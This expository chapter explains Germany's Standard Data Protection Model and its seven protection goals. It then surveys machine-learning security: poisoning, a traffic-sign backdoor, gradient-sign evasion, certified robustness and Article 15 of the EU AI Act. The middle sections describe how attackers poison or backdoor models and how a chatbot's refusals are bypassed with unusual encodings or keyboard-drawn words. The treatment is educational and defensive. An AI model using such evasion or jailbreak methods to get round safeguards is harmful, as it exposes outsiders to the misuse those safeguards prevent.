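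## The German Standard Data Protection Model: from legal duties to seven goals

Data-protection law largely regulates what legitimate recipients, such as the online pharmacy, do with the data they receive. The German data-protection authorities have turned these legal duties into seven protection goals in the Standard Data Protection Model (SDM), a method for planning and checking how organisations process personal data. The goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability, plus data minimisation, unlinkability, transparency and intervenability.

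### Ten controls and two judgments

The annex to West Germany's first Federal Data Protection Act, of 1977, listed ten controls that organisations had to set up if they processed personal data by computer. For example, they had to keep unauthorised people away from the machines, stop staff from removing storage media without permission, and be able to establish afterwards who had entered which data. These controls suited a locked computing centre that stored its data on tapes. But the Act contained no protection goals to explain what the controls should achieve, which made the list hard to apply to new technology. Lawmakers revised the list several times. According to Bitkom's *Datenschutz-Reifegradmodell* (2024), a guide from the German digital industry association, it lapsed only with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

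The Federal Constitutional Court gave data protection a clearer purpose in its census judgment of 1983. The census law would have let local authorities use people's answers to correct their registers of residents. The court struck down this part and derived a right to informational self-determination from the constitution. This is the right to decide, in principle, who may disclose and use data about oneself. The court reasoned that people who cannot tell who knows what about them may stop using their other freedoms, for instance by staying away from a political meeting. It required lawmakers to tie data to a purpose, and described duties to inform people, answer their enquiries and erase data as essential safeguards. Three later goals are already recognisable in the judgment: transparency in the duty to inform, intervenability in the duty to erase, and unlinkability in the ban on mixing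 census answers with the registers.

In 2008 the same court considered a North Rhine-Westphalia law that allowed the state's domestic intelligence agency to break into computers secretly over the internet. The court found that existing rights did not protect people sufficiently against this, because someone who can search a whole computer can learn about large parts of its owner's life. It therefore recognised a right to the guarantee of the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems, using two terms from computer security. The German word for "guarantee", *Gewährleistung*, recurs in the authorities' term for a protection goal, *Gewährleistungsziel*.

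### Three new goals and their tensions

Martin Rost, of Schleswig-Holstein's data-protection authority (ULD), and Andreas Pfitzmann, who had helped design the Dresden table, proposed adding three goals to the classical three in a journal article of 2009, *Datenschutz-Schutzziele – revisited*. A later workshop presentation by Hansen, Jensen and Rost (2015), *Protection Goals for Privacy Engineering*, gives compact definitions:

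- *Unlinkability*: nobody can link personal data across domains that each have their own purpose and context.
- *Transparency*: people can understand and reconstruct all processing of personal data at any time, including its legal, technical and organisational setting.
- *Intervenability*: people can intervene in all such processing, whether it is under way or still planned.

For example, if a pharmacy's delivery service and its advertising department know the same customer under different numbers, neither can easily add the other's data to its own. Hansen and her co-authors' definition is narrower than TU Dresden's, which covers any two items. It would allow the delivery service to link two of the customer's parcels.

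They also arrange the six goals as three pairs of opposites on a six-pointed star. Confidentiality is opposite availability, because complete confidentiality would let nobody reach the data and complete availability would let everybody reach it. For example, a pharmacist on night duty may urgently need a customer's list of medicines that the access rules reserve for a colleague. Integrity is opposite intervenability, because the organisation wants its records and procedures to stay as it defined them, while the customer may want a past order for sedatives removed. Unlinkability is opposite transparency, because the pharmacy can tell a customer which employees have looked at her orders only if it keeps a log that links employees to customers.

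The definitions conflict less than the star suggests. Hansen and colleagues define integrity as excluding only unauthorised or undetected changes, so a documented correction at the customer's request does not violate it. Likewise, the night pharmacist's access does not violate confidentiality if somebody authorises her in time. The remaining conflicts concern the side effects of particular mechanisms and who decides what counts as authorised. The axes help find such conflicts, but they do not show that strengthening one goal always weakens its opposite.

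### From proposal to official method

The conference of Germany's federal and state data-protection authorities, the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK), asked lawmakers in March 2010 to write the goals into data-protection law. In autumn 2015 it recommended version 0.9 of its method, *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (2015). A year later it took note, with approval, of a trial version, *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (2016), with Bavaria abstaining. Version 2.0, of November 2019, covered the individual requirements of the GDPR much more fully. The current version, 3.1, *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (2024), dates from May 2024. Its main change from version 3.0 is a new chapter on the means of processing.

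Eighteen German authorities advise and inspect organisations under the same regulation and ought to reach the same conclusions, which was one reason to standardise the method. Organisations do not have to use the SDM, but the Federal Office for Information Security recommends in its catalogue that they check whether they apply it and give reasons if they depart from it.

Version 3.1 was still current when the ULD published its annual report, the *Tätigkeitsbericht 2026*, but a revision was under way. The working group had looked into why too few organisations use the SDM and concluded that the model works well for translating between law and technology but lacks step-by-step instructions for an actual inspection. Experienced data-protection officers can develop their own procedure from it, while those with only a few hours a week for the task want more guidance. The group is therefore preparing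 a special edition under the motto "from model to method".

### How the regulation becomes seven goals

Lawyers and engineers first need a list of what the GDPR requires technically. Its requirements are scattered over many articles, and some are much more concrete than others. Article 5 states several directly, such as purpose limitation, which means using data only for the purpose for which they were collected. The authorities had to infer others. For example, the GDPR obliges organisations to report data breaches, and they can only report breaches they notice, so the authorities inferred a requirement to monitor processing appropriately.

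They arrived at 23 central requirements in this way. Two further entries apply only in certain situations: managing consent, where the processing relies on it, and carrying out orders from a supervisory authority. The authorities then assigned the entries to the seven goals, as in these examples:

| Requirement | Main source in the GDPR | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Article 5(1)(b) | Unlinkability |
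| Accuracy | Article 5(1)(d) | Integrity |
| Storage limitation | Article 5(1)(e) | Data minimisation |
| Being able to prove compliance | Article 5(2) | Transparency |
| Erasure | Article 17(1) | Intervenability |
| Profiling without errors or discrimination | Article 22, recital 71 | Integrity |
| Recovery after an incident | Article 32(1)(c) | Availability |
| Resilience | Article 32(1)(b) | Availability, integrity, confidentiality |
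| Regular evaluation of the measures | Article 32(1)(d) | None |

The goals have legal content that the engineering definitions lack. Data minimisation means restricting processing to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose. It covers how much data an organisation collects, how long it keeps them and how many people can see them. A pharmacy that hides customers' birthdays from its packing staff therefore minimises data without deleting anything. Intervenability requires the organisation to grant people's rights promptly and effectively, and to be able to intervene in its own processing at any point from collection to erasure. Transparency applies, to different degrees, to the people affected, those who operate the system and those who supervise it.

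The SDM interprets even the three classical goals from the point of view of the people affected, which changes them somewhat. An ordinary security analysis might give an HIV clinic's mailing list a low priority if it has little commercial value, but a leak could greatly harm the patients. The SDM also interprets integrity very broadly, to include accurate data, systems that keep to their specification, and automated assessments that do not discriminate. A score can discriminate even when all the data behind it is correct and unaltered.

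Intervenability at least partly covers eleven of the 25 entries, whereas unlinkability covers only one. The authorities treat regular evaluation as a recurring process that applies to all the requirements, and do not assign it to any goal.

The Datenschutzkonferenz writes that all the requirements derive completely from the GDPR. This is plausible, but the conference had already demanded the goals six years before the GDPR came into force, and found afterwards that they needed no fundamental change. The authorities therefore derived the requirements from the law and sorted them into categories they already had. The list is still easier to check than Parker's six elements, because a critic can go through the GDPR and look for a missing duty.

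### Erasing a customer's profile

Suppose the woman who bought a skin cream asks the pharmacy to delete her customer profile. Article 17(1) gives her this right under certain conditions, for instance if the pharmacy no longer needs the data for their original purpose. There are exceptions, and tax law may require the pharmacy to keep the invoice. The pharmacy must settle these legal questions itself, because the SDM does not cover them.

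The authorities infer from this article that data must be erasable. The GDPR does not define erasure, but according to the DSK, data are legally erased when nobody can process them any longer. Pressing "delete" is therefore not enough if a copy remains in the advertising database. Even a single text document may still contain passages that its author thought were deleted and that do not appear in print.

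The model treats erasability as part of intervenability, and the main measure it lists is being able in practice to compile, consistently correct, block and erase everything stored about a person. The pharmacy also needs a contact point for requests and a way to check who is making them, since otherwise a stranger could have the customer's profile deleted.

The pharmacy then specifies the measure, for example by requiring an employee to delete the profile from four named databases within two weeks. An inspector can test this by submitting a deletion request and searching all four afterwards. If the profile is still in one of them, the actual state differs from the target, and the inspector translates this difference back into legal terms as a possible violation of Article 17.

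Deletion also serves other goals. When the pharmacy automatically deletes profiles after two years without an order, it limits storage and so minimises data. Deleting a wrong address serves integrity. Backups are the first measure listed under availability, but restoring an old one can bring deleted data back. The six-pointed star does not show this conflict, since it pairs availability with confidentiality and intervenability with integrity.

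### The grid and the cube

To find where measures are needed, an analyst divides the processing into personal data, systems and services, and processes. Combining these three components with the seven goals gives a grid of 21 cells. For intervenability, the customer's data need a field that can mark her profile as blocked, the system needs a delete function that reaches every database, and the process needs an employee who answers requests. If any of these is missing, she may be unable to exercise her right.

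Version 3.0 presented the "SDM cube", which combines the seven goals with nine groups of operations, such as collecting, storing, merging and deleting, and with three levels (business process, application and infrastructure). This gives 189 cells. The authorities do not expect a separate measure for each cell. For simple processing with normal risk, they consider it enough to distinguish four phases in the life of the data.

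The cube is helpful because the same goal requires different things at different levels. At the level of the business process, the pharmacy gives a customer a receipt to prove that it has answered her request. The application has to record that it issued the receipt, and the database underneath needs a technical log. But the cube will not help an analyst find a goal missing from its list or a database the analyst does not know about.

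### Goals that organisations meet by degrees

According to the DSK, the goals can be understood as *Optimierungsgebote*, or commands to optimise. The term comes from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, who distinguished principles from rules in his *Theorie der Grundrechte* (1985). A rule is either followed or broken, whereas a principle requires people to realise something as far as is legally and factually possible. They can therefore satisfy a principle to different degrees and have to weigh it against other principles.

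This reading works well when goals conflict. Suppose the pharmacy logs every action of its employees so that it can later show who opened a customer's file. This makes the processing more transparent, but a manager could also use the log to monitor how fast people work. The Datenschutzkonferenz gives full logging as an example of a measure that creates a new risk, which the organisation then has to assess and reduce. The pharmacy might log only access to health data, encrypt the log and store it on a server that neither the manager nor the ordinary administrators can read. This would protect staff considerably better while making the processing slightly less transparent to customers.

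Commands to optimise fit less well with the individual rights that the authorities also place under the goals. Once the conditions of Article 17 are met, the pharmacy must erase the data, and a 95 per cent success rate does not help the customer whose profile remains. In Alexy's terms, this duty is a rule, and optimisation applies to the effort the pharmacy puts into making failures unlikely.

The authorities also limit the weighing. In ordinary information security, a company may decide to accept a risk or transfer it, such as to an insurer. Under the GDPR, it may not do either instead of taking protective measures, because the risk falls on other people. It may accept only the risk that remains after it has reached an appropriate level of protection. If it cannot reach that level, it must not start the processing.

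### KORA and the American objectives

Another German method, KORA (*Konkretisierung rechtlicher Anforderungen*, or "making legal requirements concrete"), is based more closely on the constitution. The computer scientists Volker Hammer and Ulrich Pordesch and the lawyer Alexander Roßnagel developed it in the early 1990s and applied it to office telephone systems. Designers start from constitutional provisions and derive legal requirements for the technology, then more specific legal criteria, then technical goals and finally concrete design proposals.

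The designers of a telephone, for example, might begin with informational self-determination. This implies that callers should be able to influence who learns of their calls, and the resulting criterion is that callers can decide this for themselves in each case. The technical goal is then to let callers withhold their numbers, and the proposal is a button that does so. Someone who objects to the button can trace the stages back and identify the inference they reject.

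The SDM involves less of this step-by-step reasoning because its seven goals are fixed in advance. But it is quicker to use, and an authority that inspects two pharmacies can compare them under the same headings. KORA requires fresh legal work for every technology, and two competent teams may well arrive at different criteria. However, it can produce new goals, whereas adding a goal to the SDM requires a decision by the DSK.

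The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) arrived at a similar set of goals without deriving it from a general data-protection statute. In *An Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management in Federal Systems* (2017), Sean Brooks and colleagues proposed three objectives to complement confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Predictability* means that individuals, owners and operators can make reliable assumptions about personal data and their processing. *Manageability* means that the data can be administered in fine detail, including by changing, deleting or selectively disclosing them. *Disassociability* means that a system can process data or events without linking them to people or devices beyond what its operation requires.

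These correspond roughly to transparency, intervenability and unlinkability, but differ in important ways. Manageability is a capability of the system that might be available only to its administrator, whereas intervenability in the SDM includes enforceable rights of the people affected. Disassociability depends on what the system needs to operate, which the operator largely determines. Under the GDPR, the pharmacy also has to justify the purpose of the processing. Predictability is less demanding than transparency in one respect, because people can sometimes reliably predict what a system will do with their data without knowing everywhere the data go.

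The two approaches are very different but produced similar goals, which is some evidence that the goals capture real concerns. The evidence is not strong, because American and European privacy principles share much of their history and both groups of experts knew the literature on them.

### What the seven goals leave out

An organisation can meet all seven goals and still break the law. Before applying the SDM, it has to establish that its purpose is legitimate, that it has a legal basis and that the intrusion into people's rights is proportionate. Suppose the pharmacy sells a list of customers with skin diseases to an advertiser without a legal basis. It might reduce the list to the necessary fields, encrypt it, document the sale and delete names on request. These measures would limit the harm, but the sale would still be unlawful.

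The DSK states this limit, and it is sensible to ask whether an organisation may do something before asking how it can do it safely. But the goals therefore cover only the part of data-protection law that technical and organisational measures can implement. Article 5 also requires processing to be fair, yet fairness is not listed separately among the 23 requirements and appears mainly in the one about profiling.

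Assigning purpose limitation to unlinkability is harder to defend, because linking data is neither necessary nor sufficient for violating purpose limitation. The DSK defines unlinkability as the requirement that personal data not be combined, particularly if they were collected for different purposes. A pharmacy can violate purpose limitation without combining any data, for instance by using the telephone numbers it collected for deliveries to ask for political donations. Conversely, a pharmacist who combines two orders to check whether the medicines interact may be acting within the original purpose.

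The authorities partly close this gap through the measures they list, which include limits on who may use data and a regulated procedure for changing a purpose. Both would apply to the donation calls. Under the planning instructions, the measures should go further and exclude every use outside the approved purposes, but this only restates purpose limitation. An engineer who knows only the name and definition of the goal might separate the databases carefully and overlook misuse of a single database.

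The attacker's role is also unusual, because the DSK considers risks from the organisation's own activities. The pharmacy therefore has to protect its customers partly against itself. Technology alone can hardly achieve this, because the pharmacy chooses the measures, holds the keys and could switch the log off. The SDM therefore relies on documentation, rights for the people affected and outside inspections. Instead of defining how strong an attacker can be at most, it assesses risk by how severe and how likely a harm would be. This approach is workable for an inspection, but it makes "unlinkability" a weaker assurance than in the Dresden work, where one can ask exactly which observer cannot connect two messages.

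### Knowing where the data go

Several of the goals, most clearly transparency, can be checked only if somebody knows the path of the data. The SDM defines transparency as the ability of the people affected, the operators and the supervisors to tell which data an organisation processes, when and for what purpose, which systems it uses, where the data flow and why, and who is legally responsible at each stage. The listed measures include documenting data flows, network plans and interaction with other processing. The DSK regards documented interfaces as decisive for controlling and checking data flows.

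Other goals depend on the same knowledge. The pharmacy keeps data for different purposes apart by closing interfaces between systems, so it has to know which interfaces exist. If an authority suspends transfers to a country outside the EU, the pharmacy has to know which recipients are in that country so that it can stop sending them data. To erase a customer's profile, it first has to compile everything it has stored about her.

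For an ordinary database this is laborious but possible. If the pharmacy has trained a model on past orders, it can document that the orders went into the training program and which server the model runs on, and it can correct or block an individual prediction. But when the woman who bought the cream asks for erasure, the pharmacy cannot compile what the model holds about her, which is the first step of the listed measure. The authorities have since applied all seven goals to AI systems in separate guidance.

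## Integrity and availability in machine-learning attack taxonomies

Security researchers applied confidentiality, integrity and availability to learned models long before the data-protection authorities began to address AI. In doing so, they changed the meaning of integrity and availability, which in machine-learning security mostly concern the errors an attacker can cause a model to make.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced this usage with the example of an intrusion detector, a program that learns to sort network traffic into normal and hostile. In an integrity attack, the detector accepts hostile traffic as normal. In an availability attack, it misclassifies so much traffic, normal and hostile, that it becomes useless, and the administrator may have to switch it off.

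Suppose the online pharmacy receives 10,000 legitimate and 1,000 spam messages in a day, and a learned filter decides which of them reach the staff. A spammer who disguises his messages so that 50 more get through attacks integrity, while a rival who causes the filter to block 3,000 customers' messages attacks availability. In both attacks the server keeps running and nobody alters a file. An administrator who watches only the filter's overall accuracy would notice the rival's attack but might miss the spammer's, because 50 extra errors lower accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

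Four years later, in *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) associated availability attacks mainly with blocking harmless items. If a spammer gets 900 of his 1,000 messages through, he has attacked availability under the earlier definition, because the filter is now useless, but integrity under the later one. The later paper explains the two terms by the filter's role in guarding a system. The filter's integrity goal is to keep attackers away from what the system contains, and its availability goal is to keep them from disrupting the system's normal work, so both words originally referred to the system behind the filter.

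### Poisoning and evasion

An attacker can cause errors during training or afterwards. In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker tampers with training, for instance by supplying misleading examples. In an *evasion* attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters its input.

Barreno and colleagues tested poisoning on SpamBayes, a filter that learns from a user's mail how strongly each word suggests spam. Their attacker sends emails full of ordinary words. The user correctly files them as spam, and after the next training those words count against every message that contains them. The test inboxes held about 1,000 messages, half of them spam. Attack emails containing 90,000 common words greatly reduced availability but improved integrity. When they made up 1 per cent of the training mail (about ten messages), the filter correctly classified 47 per cent of legitimate mail, down from 97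 per cent, and 99 per cent of spam, up from 80 per cent.

The researchers also tested a defence that trained the filter with and without each new email, then compared the errors on a set of test messages before accepting the email for training. This caught every email of the kind just described. It caught far fewer when the attacker wanted to block one particular future message and filled his emails with the words he expected it to contain. Even when he guessed every word, the defence caught only a quarter of the attacks, probably because the test messages had little in common with the target.

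A *backdoor* is harder still to find by testing. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes an attack on a model that recognises traffic signs. The attacker adds training pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticky note on them, labelled as a speed limit of 100. The trained model recognises ordinary stop signs correctly, so the usual tests find nothing wrong, but it classifies any stop sign with a yellow note as a speed limit.

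For evasion, an attacker who knows the model's parameters can reuse the arithmetic of training. The training program keeps the example fixed and changes the parameters θ to reduce the error *L*. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input *x* to increase the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ; x, y))

Here *y* is the correct answer, and ∇ₓL is the slope of the error with respect to each input value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every colour value in a photograph rises or falls by the same small amount ε. A person sees no difference, but the model may now give a different answer. The NIST attack taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) credits this method to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. It adds that an attacker who does not know the parameters can often succeed by submitting fewer than 1,000 inputs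 and observing the model's answers.

### How the definitions changed

The definitions from 2006 and 2010 suit a model that separates hostile items from harmless ones. A model that recognises traffic signs does not screen for hostile items, and its inputs may all be harmless. *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning security by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), uses definitions that also cover such models. Under these definitions, an attack on integrity induces outputs of the attacker's choosing, and an attack on availability prevents access to *meaningful* outputs, so a model that answers every request can still count as unavailable if its answers are worthless.

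| Work | An attack violates integrity if | An attack violates availability if |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | Hostile items pass as normal | Errors of either kind make the system unusable |
| Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | Hostile items pass as normal | The system rejects harmless items |
| Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | The model gives outputs the attacker chose | Users cannot get meaningful outputs |
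| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 | The model fails at its intended task in a way that serves the attacker | Others lose timely and reliable access to the service |

NIST's definition of availability is worded like the classical one. The attacks listed under it include inputs that take the model unusually long to process, which fit the classical meaning well, but also poisoning that only makes the model inaccurate. The taxonomy replaces confidentiality with "privacy", which covers both the secrecy of the model and what an attacker can infer about its training data.

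Berghoff and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "integrity" and "availability" have somewhat different meanings here than usual. They explain that common attacks on availability result from violating the integrity of a system's outputs on a large scale. On this view, the rival who blocks 3,000 messages does the same kind of thing as the spammer, only more often. The filter is still running, but its outputs are wrong and staff cannot reach mail they are entitled to read, so from their point of view it still makes sense to call this a loss of availability.

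The two problems need different remedies. If the filter's server crashes, the pharmacy can switch to a spare, but if someone has poisoned the filter, a spare server running the same model will block the same 3,000 messages. Anyone told that a model has "high availability" therefore needs to know which problem the claim covers.

### Misuse by someone allowed in

For generative models, which produce text or images, Vassilev and colleagues list a fourth attacker aim besides violating integrity, availability and privacy. In *misuse enablement*, an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. The category was already in the edition before the 2025 one, according to a blog post by Cisco, where one of the co-authors works.

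Suppose the pharmacy runs a chatbot trained to refuse to give instructions for making illegal drugs. A user asks for them in an unusual encoding. The chatbot can decode the request, but its safety training contained few requests of this form, so it answers. The attack reveals nothing about other customers, and everyone else still gets correct answers. This could be called an integrity violation, because the chatbot fails at its intended task in a way that serves the attacker. But a separate category is useful, because the possible victims are outsiders and the attacker is a user whom the pharmacy let in. Like the customer who bought one software licence and installed the program on twenty computers, he is allowed to use the system but not in this way.

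The four categories group attacks by the attacker's goal rather than by method. Prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in its input as an instruction, therefore appears under all four.

### A wrong answer from an unaltered filter

Classical integrity can hold even when a model gives the answer an attacker wants. The spammer in the earlier example can also get 50 messages past the filter by misspelling words. KASTEL's definition concerns unauthorised manipulation of data, and he does not manipulate any. He writes his own emails, as anyone may, and the filter's parameters do not change, so the model file still matches its stored fingerprint. The filter lets the spam through even though it carries out its calculation correctly.

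The same check fails to detect poisoning by email, because the mail server stored the attacker's messages unaltered and the training program used them as intended. Fingerprints help against another form of poisoning. Publishers of large training collections sometimes distribute only a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their contents. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that the publisher also supply a fingerprint of the data, so that anyone who downloads them later can detect the change. This works because the fingerprint was taken from an earlier version, whereas a poisoned email, like a forged prescription, has no earlier version to compare it with.

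Franz and Köpsell's definition, which requires information to be correct, does cover the misspelled spam, because the filter classifies it wrongly. But it also covers every mistake that no attacker caused, and applying it requires knowing the right answer. Engineers can compare an ordinary program with its specification. A complete specification for the spam filter would have to state whether each possible email is spam, and anyone who could write one would not need to train a filter. The pharmacy has only a limited number of examples that people have labelled. Berghoff and colleagues conclude that nobody can be entirely sure that such a system operates correctly, even when no one is attacking it.

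A model that does well on labelled examples can still be evaded. Papernot and colleagues point out that the theory behind training guarantees only a low average error on inputs of the usual kind. A model could even be 100 per cent accurate by this measure and still be wrong about inputs that never occur in normal use, which an attacker can look for and send.

### Requiring that the answer stay the same

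Researchers can partly avoid the missing specification by asking only whether the model's answer changes when it should not. A model *f* is robust at an input *x* within distance *r* if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The condition's attacker model assumes that the attacker can change the input by at most *r*. The condition concerns only the model's behaviour, so checking it does not require tracing how a training record influenced an answer. A single altered input within this limit that changes the answer shows that the condition does not hold.

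However, a robust model can still lack integrity. A filter that labels every message legitimate is perfectly robust, and a model can give the same wrong answer for a photograph and every slightly altered version of it. A useful model also cannot be robust everywhere. Suppose a model classifies photographs of moles as harmless or suspicious. If a photograph it calls harmless is gradually changed into one it calls suspicious, the answer must change at some point, and near that point a tiny alteration is enough to change it. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which they can prove robustness within a given distance.

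Defenders need a proof because, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned, failed attacks are weak evidence that a system is secure. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long series of defences that looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them. One team bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and another defeated 13 defences.

### A certificate from random noise

*Randomised smoothing* provides such a proof for large models. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it, and Cohen and colleagues later proved a better bound. For the photograph of a mole, it works as follows:

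1. The hospital's program makes many copies of the photograph and adds random noise to every colour value. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. The model classifies each noisy copy.
3. The program returns the most frequent answer, and uses the frequencies to calculate how far someone could alter the photograph without changing that answer.

If the most frequent answer has probability *p*_A and the runner-up *p*_B, the answer stays the same within the radius

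R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 means that 90 per cent of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. If σ is 0.5 and the model classifies 90 per cent of the noisy copies as harmless and 10 per cent as suspicious, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

Altering the photograph by a distance *d* shifts all its noisy copies by *d*. In the worst case, the probability of "harmless" falls from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). At d = 0.64 this is Φ(0), or 50 per cent, and "suspicious" can be equally likely. Below that distance, "harmless" keeps its majority regardless of how the model works internally.

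The certificate applies to the whole procedure, including the noise and the vote, but not to the original model. The program can test only a limited number of copies, so it estimates the probabilities, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the hospital can set. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the photographs harder to classify. If σ is 0.5 and the colour values run from 0 to 1, the noise already hides much of the detail.

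In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday things. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues reached 71 per cent by using a second model to remove the noise before classifying each copy. The other 29 per cent of the photographs were either wrongly classified or had no certificate. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still described building models that are both accurate and resistant to evasion as an open problem. Formal verification, which proves properties of a network directly from its calculations, had required too much computation for large models.

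A similar condition for poisoning can specify how many training examples an attacker may add without changing an answer. In one defence that Vassilev and colleagues list, engineers divide the training data into separate groups and train a model on each. Suppose the pharmacy trains 101 spam filters this way, and 80 classify a message as legitimate. Each poisoned email enters only one group, so it can change at most one vote. An attacker who adds 29 emails can reduce the majority to 51 against 50, but needs a thirtieth to reverse it. The drawback is that each filter learns from about 1 per cent of the mail.

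### Attackers who make large changes

Critics of this research object that real attackers rarely limit themselves to small changes. Vassilev and colleagues report a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector could not classify with confidence, the researchers found 100 that attackers had manipulated to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the images instead of calculating tiny changes. ID.me, an American identity-checking service, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020, with methods such as masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. According to prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get past the system.

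A certificate guarantees little about such attacks. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 values. Within a certified radius of 0.64, an attacker who changes all of them equally can change each by only about 0.0017, less than half of the smallest brightness step that an ordinary image file can store. A sticker covering 50 by 50 pixels, about 5 per cent of the picture, would still leave the picture recognisable to a person, but if it changes each value there by 0.5, the distance from the original is about 43, nearly seventy times the certified radius.

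The distance between two texts can understate or overstate the difference in their meaning. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer rewrites the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The meaning changes, but a filter that looks only at which words occur cannot distinguish the two. Vassilev and colleagues describe a chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden word but answers when the user draws the word with keyboard characters, which keeps the meaning but makes the text look very different.

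The objection is a convincing reason not to treat a small certified radius as proof that a model is secure. The certificate still has some value, because attackers may turn to subtler methods once the pharmacy has blocked the crude ones. Researchers can also replace the distance with a list of permitted changes, such as cropping, blurring or misspelling, and test or certify the model against those. But someone has to draw up the list, and like Parker's list of elements, it can't be shown to be complete. Which changes are harmless also depends on the task. Rotating a photograph of a mole should not affect the diagnosis, but rotating an arrow on a road sign changes its meaning.

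### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law now requires protection against several of these attacks. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, high-risk AI systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. According to the European Commission's page *Article 15*, providers must also state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. An ordinary spam filter is not high-risk, but a system that screens job applicants generally is, and the hospital's mole classifier probably would be too, because it is a medical device.

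The article's fifth paragraph concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Under the law, a manipulated output is thus a security problem even if nobody has changed a file. How the wording applies to misuse is less clear, because someone who gets a chatbot to give a forbidden answer may be an authorised user.

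The EU Artificial Intelligence Act separates robustness, which it links to errors, faults and inconsistencies, from cybersecurity, which concerns attackers. In machine-learning research, robustness usually includes both. Like the Act, the *AI Assessment Catalog* in Fraunhofer IAIS's *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) separates the two, with robustness under reliability and a different heading for safety and security. An engineer who reads only one heading could miss part of the problem. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) compare the legal terms with those used in machine learning and find shortcomings in the Act's provisions.

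"Appropriate" also leaves open which changes a model must withstand, how large they may be and on what share of inputs it may fail. Harmonised European standards are meant to specify these requirements, and a provider who follows them can generally presume that it complies with the law. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal commentary from 2026, gives the lack of finished standards as one reason many businesses could not realistically have met the original deadline of 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026) has since postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process of writing the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked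 to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

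## The 2025 German guidance on AI systems

Germany's data-protection authorities applied their seven protection goals to AI systems in June 2025, in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen*. The guidance is mainly for manufacturers and developers, because an organisation can use an AI system lawfully only if it was built in a way that allows this. The guidance covers every AI system except those that certainly involve no personal data, such as programs that forecast natural events, whereas Article 15 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems.

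The authorities divide the life of an AI system into four phases. In *design*, developers plan the system and collect data. In *development*, they prepare the data, train the model and validate it, which means checking whether its outputs are good enough. *Introduction* covers installing and configuring the system, and *operation* covers using and monitoring it. Combining the four phases with the seven goals gives a grid of 28 cells, condensed here to one main requirement each:

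| Goal | Design | Development | Introduction | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Record the data's origin and purpose | Document how well the model works and why | Explain the system to non-developers | Make decision-relevant output reproducible |
| Data minimisation | Start with little data | Let the model reproduce personal data only if its purpose requires it | Ship training data only with models that need them | Stop outputs that contain unnecessary data |
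| Unlinkability | Use no proxies for forbidden data | Train only for the stated purpose | None | None |
| Intervenability | Leave people time to object before training | Let people question outputs | None | Allow human review, correction and erasure |
| Availability | Keep the data accessible | Make long training runs withstand faults | None | None |
| Integrity | Check sources, labels and bias | Use representative data, build a robust model | None | Watch for changed conditions and manipulated inputs |
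| Confidentiality | Plan against leaks from the model | Test whether the model repeats training data | Limit who receives data shipped with the model | Prevent extraction of training data |

"None" in a cell means that the authors see no requirement specific to AI. Ordinary measures such as encryption, access rights and logging still apply.

The authorities also changed their definition of unlinkability, which used to concern only the combining of data. It now means that nobody collects, processes or uses personal data for any purpose other than the specified one. This would cover the pharmacy's calls for political donations, which the older definition missed. But the goal is now the same as purpose limitation, and the name "unlinkability" no longer describes it well.

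### Familiar goals with new meanings

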